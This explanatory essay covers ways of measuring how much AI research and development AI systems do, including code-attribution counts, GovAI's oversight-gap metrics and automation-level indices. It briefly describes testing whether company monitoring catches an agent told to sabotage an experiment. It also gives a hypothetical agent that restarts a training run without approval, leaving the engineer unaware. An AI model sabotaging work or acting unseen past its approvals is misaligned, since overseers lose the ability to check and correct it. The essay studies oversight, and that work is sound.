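# Measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI systems

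## AI research work and what a share of it can mean

AI research and development is the work of making and improving AI systems, from choosing ideas to running experiments and releasing models. It includes research on making those systems safe. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give some of this work to their own models. Often the model works as an agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Automation of AI research can mean anything from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that does the whole job.

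Interest in measuring AI's share of AI research comes mostly from the possibility that AI systems could speed up the development of their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Useful and dangerous capabilities could then both arrive sooner, and people might find it harder to follow what happens inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this concern and reasons to doubt it, such as limits on computing power.

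Three published figures on how much work AI does could all be right, though they look contradictory, since they count different things at different companies. Chan and colleagues cite a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month as Anthropic's figure, put the running time of the company's agents at about three times the working time of its research staff. Interpreting these figures requires some idea of what AI research work consists of.

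### How a model gets made

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives a good early description of AI research work. David Owen of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work. Four had helped to develop large language models, either at leading companies or on leading open-source projects. The other four worked on smaller-scale research, such as new model designs or the study of how models work internally.

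One example from the interviews covers all the stages. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention relates each token to the others. This takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the others, and there are many ways to pick which ones. One of Owen's participants had spent at least a month building and testing variants of sparse attention.

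The work begins with planning. In high-level planning, somebody decides to pursue, for example, an attention mechanism that needs less compute rather than better training data. Detailed planning then settles which variants to test, in what order, and what to compare them with. Owen noticed that this split roughly followed the one between senior advisers and their juniors, so some research groups already delegate the detailed planning.

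Owen calls the next part of the work "designing experiments", although most of it is engineering. A researcher writes a first working version and then has to debug it. One participant estimated that a fairly complex method would take five rounds of debugging. Performance engineering is a different kind of work, which involves changing an existing system so that it runs faster or uses less memory.

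Researchers then run the experiments. For a small model, this can mean little more than starting the program. For a large one, people divide up machines, submit jobs to a scheduler, and watch the logs for hardware failures or training problems. Only two of the eight participants described this work in any detail, and both found it a serious burden; one kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs. The people who ran small experiments barely mentioned this work. The mix of tasks therefore differs a great deal from team to team, and a share measured in one team may be a poor estimate for another.

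The next step is to analyze the results. Suppose the sparse variant made the model worse. The idea may be bad, or the code may have a bug, and telling the two apart is a large part of a researcher's skill. One participant raised the same problem about agents, asking whether a researcher who is told by an agent that a new method failed concludes that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake.

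In practice, researchers move back and forth among these stages. When they get an odd result, they form a new hypothesis about its cause and run a small experiment to test it within the larger one.

Owen's participants mostly described the work up to this point. At a company that builds large models, a change that did well in experiments still has to get into the model. OpenAI describes much of AI research as integrating an improvement into one of its core models. That requires evaluations (tests of how well a model performs), infrastructure for trying the change at scale, and monitoring for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. The successful ideas then go into a core training run. This step is risky, and someone has to judge whether a change such as sparse attention is worth including. One of Owen's participants pointed out that some methods work only at very large scale, so small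 experiments are an imperfect guide. The main training phase also takes months of planning and reserved hardware, according to Chan and colleagues.

After further training and testing, someone decides whether to release the model. Whether to launch a run and whether to release a model are both selection decisions, or choices about which candidates a company keeps, scales up or drops. These decisions take very little time compared with the engineering before them.

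### What Owen's researchers wanted to measure

I think the most useful result of the interviews is the difference between how much time a task takes and how important it is. Six of the eight participants called planning and choosing hypotheses extremely important, yet their descriptions suggest that these take up little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow.

Owen asked what would follow if an agent could implement and run a well-defined experiment by itself. One participant said it would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five of the eight participants leaned towards the first view and three towards the second. The second participant argued that researchers come to understand a new problem partly by writing the code themselves and seeing every decision it involves. If so, handing over the coding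 also removes some of the understanding that the later stages depend on.

These differences were reflected in what the participants wanted to measure. Five suggested measuring how much more productive AI tools make researchers, now usually called uplift. The two who expected the most automation preferred tests of agents working alone, while the two who expected the least were most interested in measuring productivity. Two participants wanted close attention to reliability, for instance by comparing an agent's best and average performance. Another wanted to split a task into perhaps 15 graded steps to capture partial progress. One proposed tracking how researchers spend their time. Owen suggested this as a next step, possibly using screen recordings, along with studies of whole projects, because saving time on a task may not make the project finish sooner.

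Eight people is a small sample, and Owen describes their estimates as approximate and speculative. In 2024 only two of them expected that within five years agents would implement experiments from a description in ordinary language. Those two were closer than the others, since by September 2026 OpenAI said it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The distinction between the quick, important work and the slow work has held up better than the forecasts.

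### Units and totals

Anyone who states a share has to choose a unit and a total. The unit could be lines of code, tasks, hours, dollars or decisions. The total is all the work that people and AI systems did in the period, counted in that unit.

A hypothetical month at a very small AI company shows how much AI's share of the work depends on what is counted. The team makes 100 changes to its code, of which AI writes 90. Agents log 30 workdays, counting eight hours of running time as one, and people work 10. AI leads 5 of the 20 research tasks. People make all three decisions about whether to release a model.

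| Unit | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Workdays | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Research tasks led | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Release decisions | 0 | 3 | 0% |

All four percentages are correct for the same month because each measures a different part of the work. Suppose a researcher decides to compare three kinds of sparse attention and asks an agent to write the code. The agent works overnight, and in the morning the researcher reads the results and drops two of the variants. AI wrote all of the code and logged most of the hours, while the researcher led the task and made the decisions.

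Two of the invented figures are close to real ones. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026, which makes the agents' share about 76% (3.1 out of 4.1). Campbell reported 26% for Claude, which is near the invented 25%. OpenAI's figure is a share of running time and Campbell's is a share of work that AI leads, so together they don't show that OpenAI had automated three times as much of its research as Anthropic.

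Even within a single row of the table, AI's share can depend on the unit. If the 90 changes by AI average 20 lines each and the 10 by people average 180, AI wrote half of the lines. If an agent-workday costs $200 and a person's day costs $2,000, agents account for 75% of the workdays but only $6,000 of the $26,000 spent, or 23%. These shares measure different things, and none is more valid than the others.

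Some analysts convert one unit into another to get closer to what they want to measure. Epoch AI took code changes accepted into OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. This addresses the problem that a one-line change may be trivial or may take a week to find, but it replaces a count with an estimate. On a small but growing fraction of days, a single contributor's output came to more than 24 of these estimated hours, so they can't be read as time anyone spent.

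Changes in the total also make the share hard to interpret. If agents write 180 code changes in the following month and people still write 10, AI's share rises to 95%, even though people are writing exactly as much code as before. The share is the same whether the extra 90 changes are valuable or are experiments that nobody would have bothered with when writing code took more work.

The average success rate of AI agents also depends on the mix of tasks, so a company can raise it just by giving agents more of the work they already do well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a team's work were half of each, its average success rate would be 52%. With four checks for every coding task,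 the same agents would average about 68%.

### The GovAI framework

If no single share is enough, it makes sense to collect several measures and state what each one is for. Chan and colleagues made the most systematic attempt in a March 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They propose 14 metrics and sort them by where the evidence comes from.

Five of the metrics are experimental. Researchers test AI systems under controlled conditions, for example by giving them research tasks or by checking whether a company's monitoring would catch an agent instructed to sabotage an experiment. Two of the metrics are based on staff surveys. Three are operational and track work as it happens, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI output turns out to have defects. The remaining four are organisational and cover headcount, spending, the use of compute (computing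 power) and the actions that AI systems may take without a person's approval.

Sorting by source shows who could supply each kind of information. Outsiders can estimate headcount or compute from public sources, but only the company can say how it decided to launch a training run. It may not want competitors to know, so Chan and colleagues suggest giving some metrics only to auditors or governments.

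Metrics in the same group can serve different purposes. Some concern the extent of automation, some the pace of AI progress, and others oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their central concept for oversight is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

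The invented company can illustrate this, with careful code review standing in for oversight as a whole. Suppose 40 of the 90 changes that AI writes in the first month are important enough to need careful review, and people manage to review 25, leaving a gap of 15. In the second month AI writes 180 changes, of which 80 need careful review, and people again review 25, so the gap grows to 55. AI's share of the code rose only from 90% to 95%, but the number of important changes that nobody had properly checked more than tripled.

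Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, which people mostly don't, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. AI systems can help with the checking, and if they came to make fewer mistakes than people, there would be less to check. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effect will be larger, so they want data. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from oversight itself, because a company can have skilled reviewers and good tools and still skip the review to save money or time. They also avoid saying how much oversight is enough, because people weigh safety against cost and speed differently. Their framework is better suited to tracking whether the need for oversight is growing than to setting an acceptable level.

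The metrics need to be read together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the AI's work is reliable, and more defects in AI output might be tolerable if the output is unimportant, but both at once would be cause for concern. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: many of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, so by the time they look alarming, it may be late to do much about it.

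Companies have since begun to publish along similar lines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* distinguishes among the amount of research that AI performs, the oversight of its agents and the allocation of compute. The November follow-up to OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), divides its evidence into inputs, process and outputs, and counts both lines of code changed and a measure of model capability as outputs. Counting code as an output is debatable, since the code a programmer produces is only an input to a better model.

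### Ability, use, speed and control

Much of the confusion about automation comes from failing to distinguish what AI could do, what it does, how much it speeds up research, and who makes the decisions.

Most tests measure what AI systems are able to do. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. So AI could take some part in choosing ideas, but whether any company lets it do so depends on habit, trust, cost and how well the tools fit into existing work. People can also use AI for work beyond its ability, when they are busy and accept output that they should have checked.

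Speed is harder to get at than either, and a high share of the work is weak evidence for it. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *p* of the working time on a project and does that part *s* times as fast as people did, while everything else stays the same. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

One participant told Owen that an agent could automate 60% of their time. If the agent does that work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agent is instantaneous, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work still takes the same amount of time. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' effort and become bottlenecks. Waiting for compute can also be a bottleneck.

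If agents work instantly, raising the automated share of working time from 90% to 95% doubles the formula's limit on the speedup, from 10 times to 20 times. This is the simplest example of a warning from Chan and colleagues that automating a last human bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. The formula is crude because it assumes a fixed list of tasks, and AI tends to change that list.

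Measuring results instead of work doesn't settle the question of speed either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were on the rise. Automated research is unlikely to have caused this acceleration, because researchers were still talking mainly about coding assistants when Owen published his interviews that August. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates AI's contribution to research inputs from acceleration in research output, and notes that attributing progress to AI requires further estimates. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had good access to the company and saw a good deal of confidential evidence, but much of it still had several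 plausible interpretations.

The control row of the table shows zero because people made all three release decisions in the invented month. OpenAI says its staff still choose what the research should aim at and which findings to follow up, and that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A company could truthfully say this even if AI did 90% of the work by nearly any other count. But the zero doesn't measure AI's influence on those decisions. The table would still show 0 out of 3 if, before each decision, an AI system had drawn up the options, run the comparisons and recommended one, and the person in charge had accepted the recommendation after a quick read.

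## Counts of code written by AI

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count, because programmers keep a record of every change they make. They store the code in a repository, where each saved change is called a commit. An engineer typically proposes one or more commits as a pull request, colleagues review it, and someone merges it into the shared codebase. The record shows the date, author and size of each merged change. But it doesn't show whether the author typed the code or had an AI agent write it, so a company needs another way to find out.

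### How a line gets attributed to AI

The most direct way to count code written by AI is to log what the AI tools do. A code editor or an agent can record each piece of text it inserts, and a program can later look for the same text in the merged code. This is harder when people edit the code. If an agent writes ten lines and an engineer then renames a variable in three of them, the company has to decide whether AI wrote ten lines or seven. Code copied out of a chat window may not be logged.

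Some agents also add their own name to a commit as a co-author. Outsiders can count these labels in public repositories without the company's help. However, a label covers the whole commit, no matter how much of it a person wrote, and users can remove it. Chan and colleagues note that much output will be partly human and partly AI, and point to Agent Trace, a labelling standard proposed by the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It lets a tool record the origin of particular lines instead of whole commits, but it depends on tools adopting it and on the labels surviving later edits.

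Without logs or labels, researchers can train a classifier, a program that sorts code by its style. They show it functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) that people wrote before AI tools existed, along with functions that they know AI wrote, and it learns to tell them apart. Its mistakes matter most when AI's share is low. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If AI wrote 30% of the code, the classifier flags 31%, which looks excellent. If AI wrote 5%, it flags 13.5%. Researchers can correct for this if they know both error rates:

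true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate of a classifier for AI-written code by running it on code that predates AI coding tools. The detection rate is harder to estimate because each new model writes a little differently, and people may pick up habits from the models they use.

### Which code goes into the total

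Even with perfect attribution, the percentage depends on which code a company counts. In a hypothetical week, an engineer writes 500 lines and an agent writes 6,000. Half of the agent's lines are scripts that run once, to plot a result or move files. The engineer accepts the other 3,000, a reviewer has 1,000 removed, and the rest are merged. Three months later, some of the merged code is no longer in the codebase.

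| Code in the total | AI's lines | Engineer's lines | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything written | 6,000 | 500 | 92% |
| Accepted by the engineer | 3,000 | 500 | 86% |
| Merged | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |
| Still in use after three months | 1,000 | 400 | 71% |

Counting merged code is a reasonable compromise, since somebody thought the code worth keeping and the repository records it. But it misses a lot of research code, because many experiments need code that nobody will ever merge. Some of that code matters, since a script that runs once can settle whether an idea works.

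### What the companies report

Google has announced several times what share of its new code is generated by AI. *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated* (Al-Sibai) quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October 2024 that the share was more than a quarter, and that engineers then "reviewed and accepted" the code. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the share at around 30% in 2025. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that it reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The 50% figure that Chan and colleagues cited in March 2026 was out of date within weeks.

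Google does not seem to have published a newer share since. In his July remarks to investors, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, instead talked about speed, saying that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year job in three months with the help of AI. By October he thought the percentage had lost its relevance, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, and Google was tracking productivity and quality. The change is sensible, but it ends a series that outsiders could follow. Pichai never made clear publicly whether the percentage referred to lines, characters or whole changes.

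Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives more precise figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction gives 2021–2025 as the baseline for the eightfold increase, but both baselines can't be exactly right, because output was already rising in 2025.

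Some coverage used a higher number. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, though the article gives both figures. Anthropic explains the difference in a footnote. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more for all code, including scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative for two further reasons: its attribution system has gaps, and the remaining lines include files generated automatically by other software, not written by people.

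A rough calculation supports this. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written without Claude, and now merges eight times as many, that is 800 lines. If Claude writes 80% of them, 160 come from elsewhere. Engineers typing all 160 by hand would be typing 60% more code than before they had agents. Yet Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing rather than typing, and one employee had written no code for about five months. A good part of the 160 lines is probably generated files or Claude's own work that the system missed. If engineers still typed 100 lines a day and Claude wrote the rest, its share would be 87.5%.

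The same two definitions had already caused an argument in 2025. That March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In the autumn he said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company, and that the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran once. It based these estimates on Amodei's statements and private conversations with staff, without access to the repository. They fall between Anthropic's later figures for February 2025 and May 2026. By the stricter definition, the published share was still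 only "more than 80%" about 14 months after the prediction.

The early figures for Google and Anthropic are also hard to reconcile. In late 2024, Google put the share of its code written by AI at over a quarter, while Anthropic's share, by its own later account, was in the low single digits. Anthropic's engineers were probably not that far behind in using AI. Google may have counted short completions that an editor suggests during typing, whereas Anthropic's engineers were copying code from a chat window, which attribution systems easily miss. Neither company has published enough detail to check this explanation.

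OpenAI emphasises the amount of code produced over the share written by AI. In September 2026 it reported that its researchers were contributing code faster than before, and treated this as one of several signs that research was speeding up. Its notes on method describe this data as easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how the amount of code relates to research progress.

### Estimates for public code

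Outsiders can't inspect a company's private repository, but they can study public code on GitHub. Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI wrote roughly 30% of those that American programmers contributed to GitHub at the end of 2024. This is close to Google's figure from the same months, although Google's figure is a share of all new code at the company, not only Python functions. The estimate predates the agents behind most of the growth at Anthropic.

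A more recent figure, from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that one tool, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. The article gives no source for this. Anthropic puts all commits on GitHub at 275 million a week by mid-2026, and 2.6 million is less than 1% of that. The 4.5% and the 275 million could both be right if only about a fifth of commits are public, or if the figures come from different months. The 4.5% is also a share of commits, not of lines of code.

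Surveys also cover private code, but they rely on people's impressions. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. Its 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Assistance is a much looser standard than authorship, since an engineer who types every line after asking a model how to structure the program might well count that code as assisted. As EconoTimes points out, no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

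### More lines without more work

A high share of AI-written code is weak evidence of who decided what to build. Suppose a team makes 40 changes to its code every month, and a person specifies what each one should change and how to tell whether it works. In January, people write 20 of the changes and an agent writes the other 20, all of them 100 lines long, so AI's share is 50%. By June, the agent writes 36 and people write 4, so AI's share is 90%. If the agent has also become wordier and uses 200 lines per change, it contributes 7,200 of the 7,600 lines, or 95%.

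The team made 40 changes in each month, all specified by people, but its output in lines almost doubled. The count of AI-written code would have been the same if the agent had thought up all 40 changes itself.

Rewrites can have a similar effect. The Chrome project that Pichai mentioned is refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. Doing this in three months may be very valuable, but it adds to a count of new lines just as new features would. Anthropic counts lines when they are merged, so a line still counts if somebody deletes it a week later. If an agent replaces a merged module with a new version, both versions count.

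Counting lines can also understate AI's work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The number of lines in the fixes reflects almost none of that result. The estimate doesn't mean Claude saved Anthropic four years of work, because without Claude the company would most likely have left the errors alone.

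Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in lines is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, though it takes the rise as a sign of acceleration. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. People may inflate a count if they have a reason to raise it. According to Semafor, Meta was aiming for a share similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. An engineer with such a target could ask an agent to make a change that would have been quicker to make by hand.

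People disagree about how much a given share of AI-written code raises productivity. Redwood Research guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. A reader objected that merged code has to pass review, so its quality would have had to fall sharply for this to be true, and expected at least a fourfold gain. The objection has some force for plainly bad code, but reviewers check whether code works and is readable, so a sound tool for viewing experiment results can pass review even if hardly anyone needed it. The work engineers do besides writing code also limits how much faster they can get.

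One alternative is to weight changes by effort, as Epoch AI did with its time estimates for OpenAI's Codex repository. Among 41 core contributors, a person's work for one day was estimated at more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only about two of 101 contributor-days, and the rate was around 1% in the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

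One advantage of the method is that it doesn't require knowing which lines AI wrote, since a day with more than 24 hours of estimated work suggests help of some kind. The estimates are imprecise; for the median change, the highest of the three AI models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

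### Defects and who catches them

Counts of code don't measure its quality, and there is little public evidence on how good AI's code is. Anthropic divides quality into whether code works, which it judges from logs of how often agents succeed at their tasks, and whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it, for which it reports staff opinion. There was no full consensus, but many staff thought that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Staff at Google seem less impressed. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes employees joking that AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder. Neither these jokes nor favourable impressions at a company that sells the model are good evidence of how often the code has defects.

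Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it merges. Looking back at earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company found that these checks would have stopped about one in three of the bugs responsible. This is evidence of how well Claude reviews code, mostly code that people wrote, and doesn't show how many defects Claude's own code contains. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which would waste engineers' time.

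Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. Google stresses in its announcements that engineers approve the code AI writes, but approval can follow an hour of careful reading or a glance at a summary, and a count of approved code doesn't distinguish between them.

Chan and colleagues propose a metric to tell them apart. A company would randomly sample AI-generated output, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record the kind of human review, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects, including how severe they were and when they were found. It would then report the defect rate for each level of review.

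An invented example shows why the separation is useful. In the first month, AI writes 100 changes. People review 80 carefully, and 4 of these (5%) later turn out to have a defect. They glance at the other 20, and 4 of those (20%) do too. In the second month, AI writes 200 changes, but people still have time to review only 80 carefully.

| | Careful review | Quick glance | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
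| First month | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Second month | 4 of 80 (5%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

The overall defect rate rises from 8% to 14%, although the rate at each level of review is unchanged. The rise comes entirely from changes that people no longer have time to read properly, so it doesn't show that the AI system has got worse. If the rate had also risen among carefully reviewed changes, the code itself would be the more likely cause. Real data would be messier, because people tend to review the riskiest changes most carefully, and those might still have more defects afterwards.

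Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this metric as low to moderate. It needs the same attribution that makes the code counts uncertain, plus a definition of a defect. A defect is fairly simple to define for code, but researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, and may not discover a flaw until long afterwards. Existing checks may also catch people's mistakes better than AI's, which would make AI's code look cleaner than it is.

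## Ratings of research tasks by degree of automation

Counting code leaves out other parts of AI research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Another approach is to list all the tasks in the job and rate how much of each one AI does. Economists study automation this way, usually with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. They have used it to estimate, for example, what fraction of American workers have jobs that language models might heavily affect.

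O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That covers both restarting a failed training run and inventing a new attention mechanism. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed task list for AI research alone.

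### Epoch AI's task list

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published the list in June 2026 as a first attempt, based on a literature review and brainstorming. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which the technology site Envisioning calls decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The order is close to the one Owen's interviewees described, with communication added at the end.

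The categories contain groups of tasks, and "Run", for instance, has three. The first is monitoring training and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting the runs back on course. The second is keeping large clusters of machines working and in use, and the third is keeping the models that customers use stable and fast.

The three researchers split a task if they thought AI might automate two parts of it at very different times. They were especially careful with tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training (the training that follows a model's main training phase), because people disagree about how soon AI will have such taste. They considered arranging the list by stage of model development instead, but some tasks, like writing code for experiments, would then have appeared in several stages, and others would not have fitted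 into any.

They rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how much they thought current AI systems automate it.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | All of the task |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The task, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
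| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

This invented example shows how the levels might apply to monitoring a training run. At level 1, an engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. At level 2, a model summarises the logs and the engineer works out what went wrong. At level 3, the engineer points out a fault, and an agent investigates it and drafts a fix. At level 4, the engineer asks an agent to keep the run going overnight, checks on it occasionally, and approves a restart from an earlier saved state. At level 5, the agent restarts the run without approval, and the engineer may never learn there was a problem.

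Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. They are three outsiders' judgements about AI research in general, so they don't describe any particular company. The scale also doesn't separate what AI can do from what people use it for. A task could be at level 0 because AI can't do it or because nobody has tried using AI for it, and the two cases have very different implications for next year's rating.

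The list is useful even without the ratings. Forecasters often extend an easily measured trend, such as the growth of compute or the time horizon of AI systems (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that they complete at a stated success rate). Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind such trends leave out much of the job. Fine-tuning a small language model is quite different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. The list at least lets a forecaster see which parts of the job a benchmark covers. A company could also use it to sort its usage logs, or to ask researchers how much AI helps with each task.

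### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates its own work on the same scale. The index is the first of Anthropic's three measures of the pace of AI development. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development in August at level 4, meaning that Claude "leads" the work, up from under 1% early in the year. It rated more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, and none at level 5.

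By subtraction, about two thirds of the work was at level 3, where Claude does large pieces and a person makes the decisions, and less than a tenth was at levels 0 to 2, where people do most of the work. The level 3 share describes ordinary research at Anthropic better than the 26% reported in headlines.

The ratings come largely from Claude, acting as a judge model, which grades material against written criteria. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean account of the index, adds that Anthropic's researchers built the technical proof of concept and that outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measures at a workshop. According to Park, people outside the company could verify the figure only if companies used a common method and a third party or another developer's model checked the judge.

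The line between levels 3 and 4 needs the most checking because so much of the work lies near it. Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the work and collaborates on 70%. If the judge wrongly promotes one in ten of the level 3 tasks, the reported level 4 share will be 27%. An equally small error in the other direction would hide real automation. People who did the work could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would give an error rate for each level. They may also judge poorly, since a researcher who hardly reads an agent's output may still feel in charge.

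Changing the judge is another risk. If a company uses its newest model to rate each month's work, and that model gives higher ratings to the same work than the last one did, the index rises even if the research hasn't changed. To compare months fairly, the company has to use the same judge for all of them or re-rate the old months whenever the judge changes.

The index also depends on company policy. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow the development of the most advanced models, as Amodei has proposed. A company that forbids agents to launch large training runs will have a lower rating for that task than an equally capable company that allows it.

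Anthropic was right to publish shares for particular levels instead of an average level, because an average can hide how much people are still involved. A team with ten tasks at level 3 has the same average as a team with five tasks at level 5 and five at level 1, but a person makes the decisions in all of the first team's tasks and only half of the second's. An average also treats the steps between levels as equal. The levels are in order, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 0 to 1.

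*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that company-wide shares can conceal closed loops, meaning lines of research in which AI leads every task. For example, a company might have ten lines of research, each with one task from each of Epoch AI's six categories. If AI leads 12 of the 60 tasks, the index is 20%. If those 12 tasks are spread evenly, a person leads at least four tasks in every line and has a good chance of noticing when something goes wrong. But the index would also be 20% if the 12 tasks made up two complete lines, in which AI chooses the question, builds and runs the experiment, and writes up the answer.

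*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends that companies report levels for each category of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. OpenAI already uses the same categories to report how often its agents succeed, though it doesn't give levels. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring reports similar to Anthropic's.

Reporting by category would also give some idea of who sets the direction of research. An agent rated level 5 on monitoring makes operational decisions toward a goal that somebody else chose. An agent rated level 4 on "decide" does most of the work of choosing the goal, though a person approves it. The second agent has the lower rating but probably has more influence over what the company builds.

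### How much each task counts

Converting task ratings into a percentage of all the work requires deciding how much each task counts. Suppose a team has ten tasks that together take 100 hours a month, and AI leads four of them, which together take 10 hours. AI's share is 40% if the tasks are weighted equally and 10% if they are weighted by hours. A gap like this is likely if AI takes over the short tasks first.

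Counting tasks equally makes the result depend on how finely the list divides them. Splitting one of the four AI-led tasks into five smaller ones would raise AI's share from 40% (4 of 10) to 57% (8 of 14), with no change in the work. Epoch AI's rule for splitting tasks produces more entries wherever its researchers expect automation to be uneven, which helps readers spot progress but makes the list a poor basis for a percentage.

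Weighting by hours avoids this problem, but it can make AI's share of the work shrink as AI improves. Suppose monitoring takes 50 of a team's 100 hours until an agent takes it over and does it ten times faster. Monitoring now takes 5 hours and the team's total falls to 55. If AI leads no other task, its share is 5 out of 55 hours, or 9%, whereas weighting by the original hours would give 50%. As the agent gets faster still, the share based on current hours approaches zero, and a reader who saw only that figure would think automation had barely begun.

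The calculation also changes if the agent's hours count. If the agent runs for 200 hours a month while people spend 5 hours supervising it and 50 on everything else, monitoring makes up 205 of 255 hours, or 80%.

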